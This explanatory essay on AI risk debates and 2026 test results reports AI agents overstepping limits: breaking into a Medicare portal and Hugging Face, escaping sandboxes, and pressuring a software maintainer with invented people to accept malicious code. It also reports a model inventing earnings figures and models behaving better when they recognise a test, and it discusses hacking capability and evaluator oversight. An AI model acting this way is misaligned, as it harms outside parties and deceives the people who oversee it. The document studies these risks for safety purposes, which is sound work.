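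Forecasting is a cleaner test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events. The AI Futures Project replies that the best human forecasters of 1980 would look poor today, so it sees no reason to think people have now reached the limit of forecasting skill. By late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with professionals in contests run by the forecasting website Metaculus, so the prediction may soon prove wrong.

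The dispute about control depends on how capable an opponent AI might become. Filters and access rules work against ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency faces hostile states, so it also makes sure that its own staff aren't spies. The AI Futures Project thinks people facing a superior AI would likewise need to know that it was on their side, which is the aim of alignment research. The project still values control at the early stage because it gives people more time.

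Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, describe debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes society, not objective ones about AI. That description is too strong for the first four rows of the table, where surveys, contests and experiments can at least narrow the disagreements, but it fits the last two better.

The AI Futures Project doubts that "speculative" is a coherent category. A quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more, and a hidden fact, such as a leader's secret plan, could settle that question too. The project also notes that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as unlikely because the forecasts rested on unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of the same mistake, treating deep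 uncertainty as proof of safety.

The project is right that the two kinds of risk differ only by degree. But it admits that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly told policymakers to neglect speculative risks, and their support for more research counts against that reading. The pandemic shows only that when a danger grows exponentially, waiting for research to finish before preparing can do more harm than preparing for a danger that never arrives.

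In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this reply mostly fails to address their argument. They don't think the dispute depends on self-improvement, because they see the obstacles to building and using powerful AI as largely outside the software. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong. Anyone who accepts both statements has a good reason to fund research on the case in which Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, as insurance.

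The guide also separates their economic argument from their safety argument, so a reader can, for example, agree that AI will change jobs slowly but doubt their view that controlling it will not be particularly hard.

### Abilities nobody planned

The journalist Derek Thompson took roughly that position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He finds the economic evidence normal so far, with average growth, unemployment under 5% and rising employment for radiologists. He worries more about AI that builds better AI, noting that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

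Kapoor and Narayanan answered him the same month in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he argues that AI develops abilities even its developers did not foresee, which makes its risks unlike those of earlier general-purpose technologies and justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) had made the related point that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

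Earlier technologies, such as the Comet airliner and CFCs, also surprised their makers. But the Comet's cracked cabin was a failure, whereas a model that unexpectedly learns to break into computers has gained an ability that strangers can use at once. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection here. Thompson's point is a good reason to search each new model for unplanned abilities before release, but a weaker reason to block the release unless the search finds something.

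Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Early reactor reviews had the first mark but not the second, since the reactors under review were the ones that might do the harm. President Trump's 2025 order on gain-of-function research was both precautionary and unilateral. Some measures that Kapoor and Narayanan favour also have these marks. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, for example, would be precautionary and would burden companies that had done nothing wrong. The marks help to identify a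 measure's drawbacks, but not to judge whether its benefits outweigh them.

### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan, like Wildavsky, would rather invest in resilience, which for them includes withstanding harm as well as recovering from it. Their main example is computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by fixing flaws faster, building safer browsers and paying people who reported weaknesses, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years and are now core tools for defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely than an attacker can.

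They think restriction will work badly for AI because the methods are widely known, and the openly available models are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict more and more of what people publish. The United States once tried this with encryption by limiting exports, proposing a way for officials to read private messages, and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials eventually reversed these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

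A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and open models catch up four months later. If defenders get the model first, a hospital that can fix its software in three months will be ready in time, but one that needs two years will gain almost nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, so restriction and resilience can work together.

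Resilience also depends on being able to recover. A company can repair software in days, but nobody can recall a germ once it has spread, and even Wildavsky made an exception for unrecoverable losses. The AI Futures Project adds that AI won't help defenders if their own AI is also misaligned.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged in their 2025 essay that making powerful models widely available may prevent a few companies from holding too much power, but would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They favoured making the models available cautiously and being ready to change course.

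Resilience is difficult in practice because many different people have to fund and organise it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan judged that preparations for catastrophic risk needed work but were on track. By May 2026, he and Kapoor called the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They explained that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

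### Nuclear weapons or nuclear power?

Much of the case for restricting AI is based on the control of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some concern weapons and treaties, while others concern safety rules for power stations, and the two comparisons lead to different policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power stations are the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power because the harm from a carelessly run reactor falls mainly on the country that runs it. This is only partly true, since Chernobyl's fallout crossed many borders. The distinction between civilian and military technology is also less clear for AI. The AI Futures Project points out that the US Defense Department signed $800 million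 in contracts with four companies that also sell AI to the public.

Nuclear control relies on inspectors counting and guarding enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs one or the other, and both are difficult to make. Software needs no comparable material, so several of the works Hatz reviewed propose tracking the advanced chips that developers use to train AI. Chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. But they aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and once a model exists, a thief can copy it without taking any chips. Tracking chips may therefore help to show who is training a large model, but it is much less useful for finding out who is using one.

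Governments built the first reactors and bombs, while private companies lead AI development. In 1947 the AEC could review reactors that it owned, but an AI regulator has to get its information from companies with secrets to protect. This is closer to the situation in the later nuclear industry, where companies set up INPO to inspect one another. Governments also agree far less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima.

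Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows what to avoid. After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance, and a treaty that froze one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. Toby Ord, in another of the reviewed works, examines how Soviet spies got into the American bomb programme. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system and rely on secrecy to keep rivals behind, because leaks would leave too little time for the research. This argument for starting early doesn't depend on AI being as destructive as a bomb.

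### An ordinary technology with a safety field

AI could be an ordinary technology and still warrant a dedicated safety field. Airliners are an ordinary technology, and aviation has a strong safety field. Nuclear power, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, had safety reviewers before its first serious civilian accident. Narayanan and Kapoor also credit technical AI safety research with many ideas for keeping systems under control.

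Narayanan and Kapoor differ more with the AI Futures Project about what such a field should study. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how criminals actually use AI, how it fails in hospitals and offices, and which defences stop an attack. Researchers can learn much of this from incidents, as aviation investigators do. The AI Futures Project prioritises the goals of systems that may soon be more capable than people. Researchers would have to understand those goals before the first serious failure, as engineers must understand a nuclear reactor before it fails. Methods for catching a deceptive model would help with both kinds of research. So would incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and more openness from developers, which both sides support. The project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies.

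They also disagree about which research is underfunded. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on dangerous capabilities and neglects what happens after release. The AI Futures Project replies that at major AI conferences, papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the project roughly estimates that all companies combined have 125 alignment researchers. Both complaints can be true, because a study of biased hiring software may not be labeled AI safety research, and it reveals little about how criminals use AI.

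## What tests and incidents show about AI, since 2025

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their first essay in April 2025, most arguments about catastrophic AI concerned systems that nobody had built. By December 2026, government testers had watched models break into a well-protected network without help, and AI companies had admitted that their models had entered other organisations' computers without being told to.

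### Breaking into a company network

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest hacking test. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a small company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months preparing it with the help of a security company. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. To succeed, a model had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

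OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest cybersecurity test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In April, the best model at the time completed an easier AISI network in 3 of 10 attempts.

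By the exact form of the 3/*n* rule, 12 successes out of 12 rule out a failure rate above about 22% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the models attacked the same network in all 12 runs, under conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them any passwords.

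Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation or evade a good security team. He still thought the newest models could probably break into some British organisations by themselves, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI described its results as a minimum, since better tools or human guidance might improve them. In tests on real software and hardware, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest tier.

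Attacking 1,000 networks as easy to enter as Zero Energy would cost about $168,000 in computing. Copies of a model can also work at the same time, whereas skilled human hackers are scarce. Real attacks have so far done much less damage than this calculation suggests. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* names the Canadian government and the European Commission as other recent targets. These attacks are serious, but their damage is far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

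### A trial with laboratory novices

An engineered germ could kill far more people than a hack of a government department, so it matters whether AI can teach beginners laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. A random half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

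Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and people with AI tended to get further through the procedures even when they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

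The finding of no significant difference is less reassuring than it sounds. Hong's team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a modest one. On the other hand, real attackers would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants.

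The British government took a more worried view in December 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was already helping non-experts do laboratory work they previously could not do. The randomised trial is stronger evidence for the core tasks because it compared people with and without AI, but it tested models that are now more than a year old.

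### How fast and how widely

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held for another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The tasks are largely in software and have answers that a computer can check, so the trend is a weaker guide to other work. A 50% success rate is also too low for a hospital to use a model unsupervised.

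AI's hacking ability has grown in a similar way. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded that trend.

AI has also spread widely. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and Alphabet says that more than a billion people use Google's Gemini app each month, though many people must use both. If a fault in OpenAI's models seriously harmed one user in a million each week, it would harm about 62,000 people a year. Researchers could learn from harm on that scale, as they would with technology A, if the victims knew that AI was involved.

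Narayanan and Kapoor can cite a different result. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. The tasks came from one small organisation, so the sample is narrow. The result still supports the view that doing well on tests is easier than doing a job, though that is less reassuring where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

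### Models that went where nobody sent them

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal model a research question about Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model tried a Medicare statistics website, which repeatedly blocked its requests. It then gained unauthorised access, read non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

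OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing old records, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, with an email to a public mailbox. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Marles had at first described contact between OpenAI's models and three other Australian sites as entirely normal. But OpenAI later said that the models had tried and failed to get past access controls at one site, and had retrieved data from another that may not have been meant for the public, according to a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry that a review of its records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

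OpenAI was reviewing its records because of a worse incident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to solve a test question. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind it has found. It first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, then concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies because the tasks were hard. By 25 September, it had notified dozens of outside organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, after a setup error connected the model to the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'*.

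In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent (a model working through a task by itself) acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

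Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and the companies' hacking filters off, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. OpenAI attached a similar warning to six further reports it released in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one of them, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures made them up and presented them as real.

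None of these incidents was a full loss of control, since people could still switch the models off. They were more like near misses in aviation. They partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that signs of a dangerous system would appear on small tasks first, because one incident involved a task as small as a question about skin medicines. But near misses help only if somebody notices them, and nobody at OpenAI noticed that one for two months.

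### Did the next models behave better?

Anthropic has since measured a large improvement. It tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off space for running software) and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The twelvefold drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 looks like the ordinary process of finding a fault and correcting it.

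However, Carlsmith's worry about tests applies here. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, 3.1% understates how often it would misbehave elsewhere, by an unknown amount. The improvement is also not universal. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

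### What nobody can take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, retrain it or cut off a user. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and pass on copies.

AISI found in 2026 that the best open models, those with published weights, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the same lag holds, a freely available equivalent would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability, but Haigh expects them to reach this level of hacking skill during 2027.

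Developers can build some safeguards into a model before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. When AISI tested this on models that work with proteins, it was effective, but further training could undo it.

Releasing a hacking model's weights would be permanent. Victims could undo much of the damage by restoring data from backups and repairing the flaws the model exploited, but they could not make stolen secrets secret again. Based on option value, a developer should therefore first offer a powerful model through its own servers, where the model can still be withdrawn, and publish the weights only after learning what the model can do.

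### Driverless cars

Some AI is becoming safer, much as aircraft did. Waymo found that its driverless taxis had 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, and the comparison depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic.

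Even 270 million miles is a short distance for judging death rates. At the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three fatalities over that distance. A fleet no safer than average would have about a 5% chance of having none, so even a record of no deaths would only just suggest a lower death rate. Injuries are more common, so injury rates can be compared after far fewer miles.

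Waymo's cars still make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. In November 2026, several drove into a freeway section closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company paused freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). By Waymo's account, nobody was hurt on the freeway, so California acted after a near miss, whereas regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes.

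As with aircraft, crashes of Waymo's cars are visible and the company can stop its whole fleet. Injuries per mile also give a clear measure of the cars' safety, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model that both writes software and answers medical questions.

### How the reasons stand

AI has now caused documented harm to outsiders, though so far on a small scale. Services Australia and the maintainer whom AISI's agent pestered had no part in the tests that caused them trouble. AI is also clearly a general technology, since a billion people use the same few models for very different purposes. But none of these cases involved one flaw disrupting many sectors at once.

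The evidence on scale is mixed. The Zero Energy result makes large, cheap attacks plausible, but AISI ran the test without defenders, and the best trial in biology found no clear effect. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but whether the resulting harm can be undone depends on what the model makes possible.

The argument that trial and error will fail still rests mainly on forecasts. Since the summer of 2026, companies have found faults, disclosed many of them and, in Anthropic's case, trained models that do better in the next test. A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI therefore remains a speculative risk in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But the 96% figure should trouble anyone relying on trial and error, because the method depends on tests that resemble real use so closely that a model can't tell the two apart.

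## Whether AI safety should be a field of its own

A model that can detect when it is being tested is a problem for AI safety, but solving it doesn't necessarily require a new field. Engineers were working on software safety long before language models existed, and some of them think AI researchers are repeating mistakes that have already caused harm in aviation and nuclear power.

### The case for ordinary safety engineering

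Nancy Leveson holds that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, their instructions and their managers. Dobbe (2025) applies this to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, arguing that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability, or how consistently a part does its job. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority, while a weather model can be wrong quite often without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get fresh measurements and train for surprises. Dobbe concludes that nobody can call a model safe without knowing how people will use it.

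Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned, including the dangers of constant rushing and suppressing bad news. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) One example is an American model that chose patients for extra care, using the cost of their healthcare as a measure of illness. Black patients spend less on care than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this, and testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

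Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a narrower complaint about how AI developers use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. In most AI safety cases, the developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous abilities and argues that the model is safe to release. By contrast, an aircraft maker has to show that it made careful choices from the first design onwards, not just that its test planes didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues also found AI researchers recommending "risk cases", a method that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already examined and rejected.

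### What a test of the model misses

Suppose 10,000 people a month come to an emergency department, and 100 of them have sepsis. The triage nurses spot 70 of those in time. The hospital then buys a model that flagged 90 of every 100 sepsis cases in old records and raised false alarms for 5% of the other patients. It looks as if the model will save up to 20 more patients a month.

But 5% of 9,900 is 495 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in six is real. If the nurses tire of them, act in time on only 60% of alerts and stop looking for patients the model hasn't flagged, the hospital catches 54 cases, 16 fewer than before. The hospital could instead make the model stricter, so that it flags only 80 of the 100 cases but raises false alarms for just 1% of the other patients. With 179 alerts instead of 585, the nurses might act on 95% of them and catch 76 cases, so the department would be safer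 even though the model misses twice as many patients.

Leveson and a colleague developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls whom and what feedback each controller gets. For every action in the diagram, they ask what happens if someone takes it, fails to take it, or takes it too early or too late. Then they work out why each of these might happen.

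Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on a simple linear regression model that Dutch researchers were developing to warn of sepsis in premature babies. Officially the model only advises, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on its alarms, it in effect controls the doctors, and the analysts have to redraw their diagram of the system. A doctor who doesn't understand an alarm may also order the wrong test, and neither problem would lower the model's accuracy score.

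People using a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. On their own, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important information. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict the failures either. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a test with real people would show whether they do.

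### What is different about trained models

The case for a separate field starts with Carlsmith's point that developers often can't explain how a trained model works. Nobody can say which of its billions of numbers would have to be wrong for it to give dangerous advice, so engineers can't draw a fault tree, which traces a failure to the parts that could cause it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for America's National Science Foundation, says that testing provides no guarantees. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, does provide them, but it works poorly on large models, and few people could write "harmful advice" as a formula.

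Failure rates are also unknown, and a new model makes old measurements out of date. If a model completes a million test tasks without a dangerous failure, the 3/*n* rule excludes only rates above three in a million. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users gave the model one task a week, there could still be 3,600 dangerous failures a week. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble what users ask for.

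Unlike a reactor valve, an AI model may behave better when it is being tested. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained models not to withhold or distort information, which cut such behaviour about thirtyfold, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). But when the researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested, the behaviour increased again, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the models recognising that they were being tested.

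An essay named after Leveson's best-known book, *Engineering a Safer World*, accepts her view of safety but identifies one important difference, which is that an AI agent can act on the people and systems meant to control it, for example by falsifying the logs its developer relies on. Computer security specialists are used to opponents who do this, but the opponent is seldom the product itself. STPA can cover this danger, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to do so. Analysts using the method ask what happens if a model deceives its monitor, but they need someone who understands how training shapes the model's behaviour to find out whether it would.

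Some faults make a model dangerous in almost any use, though Dobbe is right that a model's safety depends on how it is used. Weak iron made a boiler dangerous on every boat, even though nobody could have certified a boiler without knowing the boat and the crew. The agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project had a fault of this kind. Nuclear engineers borrowed fault trees from missile engineers but still needed people who understood reactors.

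### Which old methods still work

Feakins and colleagues name several methods that AI developers could adopt now. One is the hazard log, a running list of known dangers and what is being done about each. Another is the use of integrity levels, which require stronger evidence for parts whose failure would do more harm. Some developers' safety levels already resemble these. But Feakins and colleagues expect formal verification to transfer badly to AI.

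They also recommend the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This rule is harder to apply to AI than they suggest. If a safeguard costs $10 million and nobody knows whether it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth or by a millionth, the company can't tell whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

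Lessons about organisations transfer most easily because they concern people. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before leaving the company, makes a complaint that any accident investigator would recognise. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him as saying that OpenAI "springs from one launch to the next" without the layers of protection found in a nuclear plant.

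### How big the field is

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on who belongs to it. The AI Futures Project's rough figure of 125 people covers only alignment researchers at companies. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese counted full-time workers at organisations that deal explicitly with AI safety. He estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy, compared with 400 in total in 2022. Both estimates predate the incidents of summer 2026, and neither would include an engineer who makes hospital software safe.

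The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Its definition is much broader and includes work on making AI systems reliable, some of which Dobbe would not call safety research.

Spending is harder to add up, because developers' research budgets mix safety with other work. The largest recent promise covers only evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $400 million a year between them. If 600 technical researchers cost $1 million each a year in pay and computing, a generous guess, the total comes to $1 billion. That is 0.05% of the $2 trillion that the research firm Gartner expected the world to spend on AI in 2026. Gartner's figure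 includes phones and computers with AI chips, so safety's share of AI research spending must be much higher. By comparison, the American nanotechnology programme spent about 3% of its research budget on safety in 2005.

### Who checks the developers

AI companies conduct or fund much of the safety research on their own products. According to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which its models hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a setup error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and then retreated from that statement. People outside the company can't judge such a claim without seeing the records.

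Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. They can talk freely to employees except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

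In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four groups, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training.

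OpenAI's terms for Apollo are narrower than Anthropic's for METR. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts it, and no assessor can read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

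Employees also have to feel safe talking to assessors, because frightened employees will tell them less. Aviation reduced this problem by having NASA collect pilots' reports. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

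Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist, points out that those examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, force out managers and in extreme cases close the bank. She thinks evaluators look more like an internal compliance department if the company picks them and may ignore them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). She adds that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses despite their powers.

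Reports can still have an effect without such powers. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

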